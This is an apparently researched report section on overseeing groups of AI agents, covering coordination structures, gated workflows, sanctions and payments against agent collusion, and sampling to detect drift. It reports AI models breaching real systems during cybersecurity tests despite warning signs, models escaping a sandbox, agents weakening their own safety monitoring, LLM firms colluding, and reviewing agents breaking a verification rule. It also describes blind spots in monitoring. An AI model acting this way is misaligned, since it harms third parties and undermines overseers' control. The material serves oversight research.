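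The types of error are stronger evidence for having a coordinator. Independent agents overlooked facts they had already established in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% for decentralised groups and 8.3% for centralised ones. They also contradicted themselves in 16.8% of cases, compared with 9.1% for agents under a coordinator. Hybrid groups, which have a coordinator but also let agents message each other directly, misunderstood one another or mixed up their tasks in 12.4% of cases, compared with only 1.8% for centralised groups.

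These checks are expensive. A centralised group took almost four times as many turns as a single agent and, for the same amount of text, solved about a third as many tasks. The number of turns also rises faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

turns = 2.72 × (agents + 0.5)^1.724

which predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, each agent in a large group has little left for its own work. Adding agents also tended not to help where a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. Current models pass that mark on far more kinds of work than those of 2025, so a group needs a better justification now than it did then.

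A coordinator can spread errors as well as catch them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error in a group of agents as an infection. In its early stage, the error spreads if

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is the rate at which an agent passes the error along a link, δ is the rate at which agents correct it, and A is the table of who communicates with whom. ρ(A), the table's largest eigenvalue, rises as agents gain more links. It is 1 for two agents that talk to each other and 2 for a coordinator that talks to four others. If agents correct 10% of their errors at each step, an error starts to spread between the two agents when β exceeds 10%, and in the coordinator's group when β exceeds 5%.

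In the experiments, errors quickly reached every agent in groups organised around a hub, but built up more slowly in decentralised groups. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found fewer errors under a coordinator. The most likely explanation is that the result depends on what the coordinator does with an error. A coordinator that compares the agents' work can stop an error before other agents see it, while one that accepts the error will pass it to the whole group. If the payment team's lead agent works from the false assumption that a bank confirms every failed charge, all the other agents may soon do the same. Before the shop relies on the lead agent to catch errors, it should plant some and see whether the agent finds them.

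Neither study measured whether the agents stayed within limits. Structure had little effect on the ethics scores of the 90 consultancies described earlier, so a structure that produces fewer factual errors may not produce safer decisions.

### A group that communicates only through files

*pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for developing economic theory in which agents never send one another messages. Each agent reads the files that earlier agents wrote and adds its own to a shared workspace. The agents start with a rough question, review the literature, choose a model, set out its assumptions and proofs, and draft a paper. Because every stage leaves a file, a person can see which alternatives the agents rejected and can redirect the work by editing a file before the next agent reads it.

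Other agents act as gates between the stages. A gate can report a problem, its severity and which stage the work should return to, but it can't send the work back itself. The run pauses until the researcher confirms the return, overrides the gate with a written reason, edits the file or ends the run. A pass means only that the gate found none of the faults it was looking for. Zhu and colleagues limited the gates' authority because each gate is also a language model and can make the same mistakes as the agents it checks.

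The researcher also has six scheduled reviews, mostly at points where a late change would require a lot of rework. The strictest one covers the equilibrium concept, which defines a stable outcome in the economic model. Changing it later would invalidate every proof that follows. The payment team's equivalent is the definition of a failed payment, which a person should settle before any agent writes code that depends on it.

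In one trial, the prompt falsely described the American candy market as a monopoly. An ordinary agent accepted this and based its theory on it. In the gated system, a check caught the error, the researcher confirmed that the work should be sent back, and the agents rebuilt the model with two competing firms. Another gate later caught a false claim about consumers in the new model, and the agents corrected it.

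Zhu and colleagues ran five such comparisons. A human economist and a language model judged the papers without knowing which system had written each one, and both preferred the gated system's paper in four cases. In the fifth, all the checks ran, but the worst errors survived and the agents had simplified the theory too much. The gated system used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the researchers' usage allowance as the ordinary agent. Five comparisons are few, and the gated system had an expert's help and a library of standard models that the ordinary agent lacked, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from replacing messages with files.

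It does show a workable division of authority, in which the person doesn't approve every product but must agree before any agent restarts an earlier stage. Shared files would also help the payment team keep its limits, since each agent could read the original wording instead of another agent's version. They would not help if the first agent recorded the limit incorrectly.

### When the tests were not isolated

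All these limits depend on the agents' environment being set up the way the overseer thinks it is. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which it was not. Its models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

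Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner about the setup. Anthropic wrote in its first report on the incidents that neither side had known about the connection until Anthropic went back and checked. Each could easily have assumed that the other had closed the connection.

The models saw many signs that the systems were real, but tended to explain them away and continue. Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a closer study, it decided that it had trusted those statements too much. When researchers reran one model with clearer evidence that the systems were real, it acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another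 model realised its mistake during the test and stopped, but it continued in most reruns that started from earlier points in the test.

Each run involved a single agent, so the incidents provide no evidence about how groups behave. But a group's workspaces depend on the same kind of settings, and one wrong setting can affect every agent at once. If the shop makes 50 copies of its payment team's sandbox, any mistake in the original will be in all of them.

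Anthropic believes that isolating the tests as intended would have prevented all four incidents. But the company also admits that it had relied largely on isolation, and nobody noticed that it was missing. Better models reduce the danger but don't remove it. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first that the situation was simulated, which was true this time, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

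Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed. The model first tries to find a way out under close supervision, and must stop and report if it succeeds. Partners also have to check that each task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere. A monitor ends any run that goes beyond its stated limits. Checking the settings would have caught the open connection, but it would not have been enough in OpenAI's case, where the models escaped from a closed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw.

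Anthropic also changed how it words the limits, and its partners should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if the block on access fails, when the old statement would be false. The shop should likewise tell its agents not to issue refunds above $200 without a person's agreement, even though the payment system is supposed to reject them. If the agents have read only that such refunds are impossible, they may take one that goes through as proof that the shop allows it. The shop can check the block every morning by sending a $201 refund from an agent's account to a test customer, and stop the team if the money arrives.

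## Changing incentives through sanctions and payments

The online shop could penalise agents for refunds above $200 that later turn out to be improper, instead of blocking all refunds above that amount. The penalties would influence the agents' choices by changing the consequences of each option for them.

Researchers compared these two approaches long before language models. In 1995 Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed "social laws" for software agents, rules that a designer fixes in advance to keep agents out of one another's way, as traffic rules do for drivers. Later researchers used "regimentation" for hard limits that make an act impossible, and "enforcement" for monitoring combined with penalties. From about 2001 they built "electronic institutions", software that gave each agent a role, specified which messages that role could send at each stage, and penalised violations. The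 software didn't depend on how an agent reached its decisions, so the idea carries over easily to language models. So does the main difficulty, which is that a monitor can often observe only part of what agents do.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recount this history in a 2026 paper that tests enforcement on language models. The paper comes from the same group as the proposal by Pierucci and colleagues described earlier, and shares its main title, *Institutional AI*.

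### Two firms and two products

In the experiment, two language-model agents run competing firms. Each firm makes products A and B, and decides every round how many units of each to produce, up to 100 in total. Economists call this Cournot competition, because firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. Here the price of each product is

price = 100 − total output ÷ 2

One firm can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. The agents see the prices, quantities and profits of the last 30 rounds and keep their own notes, but they can't message each other. They are prompted to maximise long-run profit.

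At the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing only its own output, each produces about 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other. The researchers use this as their benchmark for competition. In an earlier study of the same market, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that agents often settled far from it. Each firm made roughly 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other, so the two had largely divided the products between them.

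Two measures show how far a pair of firms has gone in this direction. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for one product:

benchmark: 0.636² + 0.364² ≈ 0.54

80/5 split: 0.941² + 0.059² ≈ 0.89

Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across its products, divided by the mean. With two products, this equals the difference between the quantities divided by their sum:

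benchmark: (46.7 − 26.7) ÷ 73.3 ≈ 0.273

80/5 split: (80 − 5) ÷ 85 ≈ 0.882

The researchers then calculate how far each figure exceeds the benchmark. The excess is (0.882 − 0.273) ÷ 0.273 ≈ 2.2 for specialisation and about 0.66 for concentration. These two excesses determine a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). Excess specialisation above 1.5 is enough for tier 4, so the 80/5 split counts as severe collusion.

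### A written ban and a ladder of penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran three versions of the market. One had no governance. In another, the agents' prompts contained a ban on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. The prompts also contained a warning that someone might monitor the agents' decisions, but nothing happened to firms that broke the ban.

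The third version had published rules with penalties. Before each run, the system issued a file listing every status a firm could have and everything that could move it from one status to another. A program with no language model in it checked the firms' quantities every round for four signs: firms changing output in step, firms producing suspiciously similar amounts, high concentration and high specialisation. When it found a violation, another program applied the penalty the file prescribed.

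A firm first received a warning. If the problem continued, it lost 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the program could remove it from the market for several rounds. Warnings expired, and two rounds of improvement earned a credit that lowered the fine by one level. Every round, each agent read a notice of its status, its penalties and how to recover. For example, a GPT-5 Mini agent read that it had lost $1,442 in round 11, at a penalty rate of 100%.

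The published rules are a condition, but the penalties depend on aggregate monitoring by a program that checks the firms' output. Without that program, the third version would be little more than a longer written ban.

### What the penalties changed

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and paired each model with a copy of itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times per version, for a total of 90 runs per version.

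| | No governance | Written ban | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess specialisation (higher of the two firms) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The written ban had no reliable effect. Under it, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. Penalties lowered the tier in all six pairings. If penalties made no difference, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

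The threat of penalties was not enough on its own, and the program had to penalise firms in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. An overseer who copies this scheme should expect to enforce the rules regularly, even after publishing them.

It is less clear that the fines themselves reduced collusion. The notices also told firms to "diversify across commodities", and an agent that followed this advice would lower its tier without considering the fines. Testing the same notices without fines would have separated the two effects. The researchers had also tuned the penalties in trial runs until severe collusion fell, while the ban was a single fixed text. The ban might have done better if they had revised it as carefully, or repeated it with feedback every round.

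### Did customers pay more?

The tier measures how firms divide the market, not what customers pay. The table below applies the experiment's price formula and costs to four arrangements.

| What each firm makes (cheaper product / other product) | Price | Profit per firm and round | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark (46.7 / 26.7) | $63.3 | $1,444 | 0 |
| Division with high output (80 / 5) | $57.5 | $1,438 | 4 |
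| Full cartel (60 / 0) | $70 | $1,800 | 4 |
| Both firms cut all output by 18% (38.2 / 21.8) | $70 | $1,582 | 0 |

Customers pay less under the 80/5 split than under competition, and the firms earn slightly less too. A firm whose rival makes only 5 units of a product would earn most by making 57.5, so making 80 is a poor choice for both a cartel and a competitor. Yet the split gets the same tier as a full cartel, even though the cartel raises the price to $70. In the last row, customers also pay $70, but the tier is 0 because the firms' shares match the benchmark.

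The experiment's profit figures leave the same doubt. Firms without governance earned a combined $79,829 in an average run. Two firms at the competitive benchmark earn a combined $2,889 a round, so the ungoverned total equals 27.6 rounds of competitive profit. The runs lasted at least 25 rounds, and if they lasted 28 or more, the ungoverned firms earned less than competing firms would have. The penalties clearly changed the agents' behaviour, but the results don't show that they protected customers.

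*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with such outcomes. In a real cartel, firms keep prices high because their rivals would punish a price cut. To test for this, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for one round, and watched how its rival responded. They trained two versions of a small model that earned the same profits when each played against itself, 96% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When a firm cut its price by 10%, its rival ignored the cut in one version and matched it in full in the other. Of nine pricing agents without this training, only one punished price cuts. Most of the others that reached high prices followed fixed rules of thumb, such as keeping to a familiar number.

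An overseer needs to know whether agents are keeping prices high for profit or out of habit. A fine can make a cartel unprofitable, but an agent acting out of habit may not be weighing profits at all, and a different prompt or model might correct it more easily.

### How large a sanction has to be

For agents that do weigh profits, *Institutional AI* gives a simple condition. Let π_C be a firm's profit per round when it colludes and π_N its profit when it competes. Let p be the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, and S what the sanction costs the firm. A colluding firm then expects to keep π_C − pS. Collusion doesn't pay if

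π_C − pS ≤ π_N

Writing Δπ for the gain from collusion, π_C − π_N, this becomes

pS ≥ Δπ

Suppose collusion brings in an extra 100 and the overseer catches one case in five. The sanction then has to be at least 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500. If the overseer catches only one in fifty, the sanction has to be at least 5,000.

False alarms make collusion harder to deter. If innocent firms also face a sanction with probability f, competing earns only π_N − fS, and the condition becomes (p − f)S ≥ Δπ. With p at 0.2 and f at 0.1, deterring a gain of 100 requires a sanction of at least 1,000. If the detector accuses innocent and guilty firms equally often, no sanction is large enough to deter collusion.

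In the simulated market, each firm would earn $1,800 per round in a full cartel and $1,444 without one, a gain of $356. A fine of 35% of the cartel profit is $630, so it deters a firm only if the chance of detection is at least 356 ÷ 630, or about 56%. If the fine takes the whole profit, a 20% chance is enough. Fines that last several rounds would lower both of these percentages. But an overseer can't take more than a firm has, so no sanction will deter an agent, whichever agent it is, if the chance of detection is low enough.

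The payment team has the same problem on a smaller scale. If an agent earns one point for each recovered payment, and audits catch one in fifty double charges, the penalty for each one caught must be at least 50 points. The points must also influence the agent's behavior, and they may not. Promised tips didn't reliably improve models' work in tests by Meincke and colleagues. A deduction that doesn't affect what the agent does next counts as zero in the condition.

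### When nobody measures the harm

If a harm never shows up in the overseer's measurements, p is zero and no sanction is large enough to deter it. For example, the two firms that each cut output by 18% keep the same shares, so the checks on concentration and specialisation don't detect the cut. The check for simultaneous changes might detect it, but probably not if the firms made the cut in small steps. Strict penalties on dividing the market could even push profit-seeking agents towards this arrangement, which is worse for customers than the 80/5 split.

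Rewards have a similar weakness. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. It argues that most jobs consist of several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. If the measurable task earns a bonus, workers give up more money for every hour they spend on the rest.

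Suppose a payment agent has 100 units of computing time to divide between recovering failed payments and keeping the code easy to change. The shop can count recovered payments every day, but may not discover for years that the code has become hard to change. An agent with no bonus, told to do both, might spend 50 units on each. If it earns a point for every recovered payment and acts to earn points, it gains by spending all 100 units on recovery. A larger bonus only strengthens that incentive. The Durham bonus for coal had the same fault because it paid nothing for keeping stone out of the tubs.

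The shop could find a way to measure the neglected task, or make the bonus small. It could also give the two tasks to different agents, so that a strong reward for one doesn't draw effort from the other. This would conflict with the earlier advice to keep closely connected tasks together, so the shop would have to decide which problem is worse.

The argument for a fixed wage assumes that workers do a reasonable amount of unrewarded work. Language-model agents seem to meet this assumption fairly well, because they follow instructions without pay. Adding a score for agents that already divide their time sensibly could therefore make their work worse.

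### Why some fines work and others don't

Experiments with pricing agents provide a cleaner test of fines. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Garra's index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the price a monopolist would charge.

With no regulator, the agents reached 0.569 on the index. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market lowered the index to 0.242. In another version, the agents received no warning, but a hidden formula deducted damages from their profits. The deductions grew with how far prices rose above the competitive level and how long they stayed there. The index fell to 0.080. The agents saw only their reduced profits, and their notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Because no advice came with the deductions, this is better evidence that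 money had an effect than the market with two products provides.

Garra took the idea of growing damages from the economist Joseph Harrington's 2005 model of cartels. In that model, damages that rise with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, while a fixed fine has no effect on that price because the fine is the same regardless of the overcharge.

Each version had only seven runs, all on one model. The wording of the prompt mattered more than any penalty. The agents in the runs above had instructions not to "take actions which undermine profitability". When Garra instead reminded them that lower prices usually sell more, the index was −0.166 without any regulator. Before designing fines, an overseer should therefore check whether a sentence in the agents' instructions is causing the problem.

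Fines failed in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), which used a similar pricing game. A language model acting as a warden decided on the fines, and a collusion score based on profits fell only from 0.442 to 0.393, well within the range of chance. The deterrence condition suggests that the fines were too small. Without fines, the agents earned 27.4 per round, compared with 22.3 under competition, so collusion accounted for about 18% of their profit, while the warden's fines generally came to a few percent of it. The agents also ran on a small, seven-billion-parameter model that may not have understood the game well, since it raised prices and earned less when the researchers told it to avoid collusion.

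The same work shows how hard it can be to raise p by reading what agents write. The researchers altered the model's internal activity while it reasoned, and could move its profits from the competitive level to 78% of the way to the monopoly level. Another model, which read the reasoning, put the likelihood of collusion at 32 to 34% throughout. A detector that checks prices and quantities doesn't have this problem.

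Fines may also come too late. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that check each other's code. A rule allows an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but messages are limited to 200 characters and the logs are at least 2,000 characters long. An agent earns 10 points for a correct verdict, and accepting usually earns those points. New agents reject everything, as the rule requires, but after some rounds both usually start accepting without the log. Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point and continued it under different conditions.

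| What changed after the pair had begun to break the rule | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| A 10-point penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| No more rewards, and a notice saying so | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Both agents lost their memory and the rewards stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

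The percentages are the share of rounds in which both agents accepted. The unexplained penalty had no statistically clear effect on any model. It roughly cancelled the usual reward but didn't exceed it, so a larger penalty might have had more effect. Explaining the penalty made a large difference for GPT-6-Luna and a much smaller one for the other two models. Replacing one agent in a pair didn't help for long. While the rewards continued, the remaining agent and a new agent running a different model were both accepting again in 69 of 90 runs.

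The most practical remedy was to fix the rule. When Cahyono removed the limit on message length and planted faulty code, agents that had been approving everything read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. The rule they had broken was one that no agent could follow and still get work approved. Before penalising agents for breaking a rule, an overseer should check that they can do their job without breaking it.

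Another approach, tested in *Breaking the Secret* (2026), is to make agents pay a deposit before they start work, which they forfeit if they are caught colluding. Other agents can report them anonymously, but must also put down a deposit so that they risk losing money if they make a false accusation. Without the deposit for honest behaviour, all agents colluded. With moderate deposits, the collusion rate fell close to zero in most settings. When colluders could find out who had reported them, agents mostly kept silent and collusion rose. In a version of the scheme with one safeguard removed, collusion among DeepSeek agents rose again at very large deposits, to 53%. The condition pS ≥ Δπ would explain this increase only if the larger deposits also made detection less likely.

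### Steering agents with payments

An overseer can also pay agents for doing the right thing. In some situations, the overseer has to offer the money but doesn't have to pay most of it.

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hunter who goes for hare always gets 0.5. Two hunters who go for stag together get 1 each, but one who tries it alone gets nothing. If both are hunting hare, neither has a reason to switch, although both would be better off hunting stag. Now suppose an overseer promises 1 to anyone who hunts stag alone, plus a small bonus to anyone who hunts stag at all:

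| A hunter's own choice | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stag, without payments | 1 | 0 |
| Stag, with payments | 1 + bonus | 1 + bonus |

Stag is now the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Once both have switched, neither hunts stag alone, so the overseer pays only the small bonus and not the promised payment of 1.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) proved in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* that this works in general for games in which all players move at once, assuming only that the players are no-regret learners. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single best action. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

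The theorem shows that an overseer who can make payments up to a fixed limit each round can steer such players to any chosen pure Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which each player takes one definite action and can't gain by being the only one to change. As the number of rounds grows, the average payment and the share of rounds in which players depart from the target both tend to zero.

The size of the bonus involves a trade-off. A player who departs from the target in a share δ of the rounds gives up at least δ times the bonus per round on average. This loss can't exceed the player's average regret, so

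δ ≤ average regret ÷ bonus

A smaller bonus costs the overseer less per round but lets players stray from the intended outcome for longer, and the overseer has to pay the promised compensation while they do. In the proof, the bonus therefore shrinks slowly as the number of rounds increases. For two players whose total regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, the formula gives a bonus of about 0.28 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.09 over a million. A player who always hunts stag would collect about 2,800 in bonuses in the shorter game and 89,000 in the longer one, so the total rises even though the bonus per round falls.

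Zhang and colleagues also proved that steering can fail with any fixed total budget, so the total has to be able to rise. Players can stay in the worse equilibrium whenever the payments on offer leave it stable, and play whatever collects the money when the payments would make it unstable. After a limited number of such rounds, the budget is gone and the players return to the worse equilibrium for good. They have little to regret, because hunting hare is the best response to a partner who hunts hare. A shop that sets aside a single sum to teach its agents good habits therefore has no guarantee that the habits will last once the money runs out.

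### What the theorem assumes

Language-model agents may break several of the theorem's assumptions:

- **The agents learn from their results.** *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that models had shrinking average regret in many repeated games and for many patterns of losses, but not for all. Those models are long out of date. Teo's agents, described earlier, kept contributing to the common pot although each token cost them 0.6, which is a regret that never shrinks.
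- **The payments count for them.** The theorem adds payments directly to what players want. An agent that ignores its score, or only starts to care about it because the prompt mentions it, doesn't fit this description.
- **The overseer knows what each outcome is worth to the agents.** *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) partly removes this requirement. An overseer can make offers, watch how agents respond and work out how they rank their options, but only if they are no-regret learners.
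- **The target is already an equilibrium.** Two hunters who both go for stag have no reason to stop. But if a payment agent always gains by skipping tests, careful testing is not an equilibrium, and the shop would have to keep paying at least as much as skipping is worth.
- **The same agents play for a very long time.** An upgrade, a wiped memory or a poor summary can undo what the agents have learned, and the overseer has to start paying compensation again.

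Steering agents with payments also depends on how much the overseer can observe. In games with several steps, Zhang and colleagues distinguish between observing a player's whole plan and observing only the moves it makes. If the overseer sees only the moves, no fixed limit on payments per round is enough to steer players in every game, but steering is still possible if the limit can grow with the length of the game. An overseer of AI agents normally sees only their moves, because an agent's statement of what it would have done isn't reliable evidence.

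For now, the theorem is more useful as a design hint than as a guarantee. If agents avoid a good practice only because it fails when others don't join in, the overseer can promise to protect any agent that follows it alone. In the payment team, an agent that waits for a colleague's test results may miss its own deadline if the colleague skips the tests. The shop could promise not to count such delays against it. If everyone then tests, the shop will rarely have to excuse a delay.

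### Markets with many owners

Sanctions and payments become more important when agents belong to different companies. A shop can rewrite its own agents' instructions or restrict their access, but it can influence a bank's agents only by changing what they gain from dealing with the shop.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) proposes designing such markets deliberately. It describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. A completely sealed market would be useless, so designers have to decide its permeability, which is how far events inside may affect the outside economy and the reverse. Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards in place before trading starts, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and people will often be unable to intervene in time. For example, a platform for settling disputed charges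 could let agents negotiate freely but release the money only at the end of the day, which would make the market less permeable and leave time to check the results.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists further tools from human competition law: fines, bans from bidding, leniency for cartel members who confess, and rewards for whistleblowers. In 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for agreeing, among other things, not to hire each other's employees. Those companies had money, a reputation and future business to protect. An agent may have none of these, and its owner can get around a ban by starting a copy under a new name. It can also be hard to establish which of several agents caused a harmful result, or whether their cooperation was harmful at all.

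A platform can avoid part of this problem by penalising the owner. Suppose a bank's agent can gain $100 by misrepresenting a disputed charge, and the platform detects one such case in five. To deter this, the platform would have to hold a deposit of at least $500 from the bank for each dispute its agents handle, and keep the deposit when it finds a false claim. The deposit has to stay in the bank's name so that replacing the agent doesn't release it. The bank then also has a reason to watch its agents, and it can see far more of what they do than the shop can.

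## Detecting drift and deciding when to step in

A deposit deters nobody if the overseer never finds the false claim, and a limit on access stops working once someone has changed the wrong setting. An overseer who has given up approving individual actions therefore still has to watch the group. For the online shop, that means keeping track of four things:

| What the shop watches | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
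|---|---|---|
| Results for the whole team, such as failed payments and complaints | Faults that harm many customers | Good figures that the team reached in a bad way |
| A random sample of actions | Common faults, even minor ones | Rare faults |
| Messages and notes between agents | New habits, and warnings that other agents ignored | Habits that no agent wrote down |
| The conditions themselves, such as models, prompts, permissions and the summariser | Changes that make old tests invalid | Drift while the conditions stay the same |

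Results alone would not have been enough to detect drift in the historical cases, since ISE's shipments looked excellent while its teams were drawing up their rules on lateness. Changes in the conditions are the easiest to detect, because a program can compare every setting with the approved version once an hour. Any difference is a reason to rerun the tests.

The records also have to come from outside the group. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, which is good evidence that agents shouldn't have permission to change or switch off their monitoring. Likewise, the shop should count payments using the banks' statements rather than the team's reports.

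### How many actions to check

Suppose 1% of the payment team's actions contain a certain fault. A reviewer who picks one action at random has a 99% chance of picking a sound one. If the picks are independent, the chance that n of them all miss the fault is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, this has to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The reviewer therefore needs to check 299 actions, which takes about ten hours at two minutes each. If the team of agents were ten times as large, the reviewer would need to check hardly any more, whereas approving every action would take ten times as many reviewers.

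But 299 sound actions show only that the fault rate is probably below 1%. At 10,000 actions a day, there could still be almost 100 faulty ones every day. Ruling out rarer faults takes far more work:

| Share of actions with the fault | Faulty actions per day | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 |

If one of the team's 10,000 daily actions is harmful and a reviewer checks 200 of them, the reviewer has a 2% chance of catching that day's harmful action. It would take 149 days to reach a 95% chance of catching at least one, and by then the team would have taken 149 harmful actions.

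A sample that looks large enough can still miss faults that are clustered. Suppose one of the 50 agents gets half of its 200 daily actions wrong and the others make no mistakes. The overall error rate is still 1%. A reviewer might prefer to read complete logs, because an action is easier to judge in context. Two complete logs contain 400 actions, but the chance that one of them belongs to the faulty agent is only 2 in 50, or 4%. Picking six random actions from each agent, 300 in total, would work much better, because the chance of missing the faulty agent is only about 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Faults can also cluster in time. If agents go wrong only when a particular bank is offline, a sample from days when it is online will not include those faults.

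Reviewers also miss some faults in the actions they check. If they notice half of them, a fault in 1% of actions is as hard to find as a fault in 0.5%, and the number of samples needed rises to 598. In Anthropic's test of command approval, people refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewers would need about 2,200 samples.

Some faults, such as a double charge, may not show in any single action, so the shop can miss them no matter how many actions it samples. To find them, it has to sample whole orders and follow each one from the first charge to the last refund.

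Drift is harder to notice than a single fault because the overseer has to detect a change in the fault rate. Suppose the shop checks 300 actions a week. It should expect about three faults if the rate is 1% and six if the rate has doubled. If it raises an alarm at six or more faults, it will get a false alarm in about 8% of ordinary weeks, or one in 12. It will also miss a real doubling about 45% of the time in any given week. If the higher rate lasts for three weeks, the chance of at least one alarm rises to about 91%. An overseer can therefore detect slow drift with a weekly sample of this size, but shouldn't react to every bad week as if the team had changed.

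### What good outside leaders did

Managers of self-managing teams also have to act on incomplete signals, since they are rarely present when something goes wrong. Druskat and Wheeler (2003), in *Managing from the boundary*, compared outstanding and average leaders at a large factory that made durable consumer goods. The leaders were not members of their teams, and some were responsible for as many as eight. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a study of 300 self-managing teams, though Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that the researchers interviewed and surveyed 19.

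Outstanding leaders investigated before they acted. They asked the team many questions, then often gathered information from people elsewhere in the company. One reported getting to a stopped production line "within a minute". Average leaders tried to solve problems with less information, and often made decisions for the team or secretly fixed its problems.

Good leaders often stepped in where a team's decision affected people outside it. One team wanted to hire a colleague who had filled in for absent members, but a new company policy favoured candidates with more seniority. The leader asked the personnel department and other leaders how they filled jobs, then told the boss about the conflict and invited the boss to the team's next meeting. The team persuaded the boss to delay the policy. Another leader showed a struggling team what each minute of a stopped line cost the company, using figures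 from the accounting department. Three months later, the team's performance had improved markedly.

Leaders left a team alone when its choice was merely unusual. One team didn't want to hold meetings, and its leader agreed as long as the members reported any problems. When management told another team to move its assembly line, its leader let the team work out how.

Many of the outstanding leaders had taken over problem teams and worked with them until they felt comfortable delegating. The shop could treat a new group of agents the same way, approving their outputs often at first and less often as clean samples accumulate. It would have to go back to frequent approval after the model changes.

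The evidence comes from interviews and surveys at one factory, and successful leaders may have described their own conduct too favourably. Some of their methods also depend on dealing with people. One leader stopped a pep talk after seeing in the members' eyes that nobody believed it, a cue that an overseer of agents doesn't get. Looking for information outside the team carries over much better to agents. For example, support staff may hear about double charges from customers before anyone finds them in the agents' logs.

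In *Leading as event management*, Morgeson describes team leadership as monitoring, diagnosing and intervening around the events that affect a team. For the shop, such events would include a bank outage, a new model or a holiday sale. These are good times to take extra samples, because clustered faults are most likely to appear then.

A leader also has work to do when nothing is wrong. In a 1989 paper (available on the website Social Science That Actually Works), Fred Emery, a psychologist who had worked with Trist, wrote that somebody still has to support self-managing groups, renew them and manage their relation to corporate objectives. The objectives he meant were the outside relationships a company must keep up to survive, not the whims of top management.

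For the payment team, support means working test systems and up-to-date bank documentation. Renewal means replacing old models and testing the new ones together. Somebody also has to tell the agents when a bank changes its terms. Otherwise, the agents can follow their instructions and still do the wrong thing, and a reviewer who checks their actions against the old instructions won't notice.

### What users can realistically oversee

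Factory leaders could usually understand what their teams were doing. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) doubt that users of AI agents can do the same. They argue that effective oversight requires knowing what a system can and can't do, seeing what it does, being able to control it and intervening in time. Developers tend to concentrate on intervention, for example by adding a pause button, which doesn't help a user who can't tell when to press it.

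Reading the records afterwards takes a long time. In one test, five agents had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. They exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

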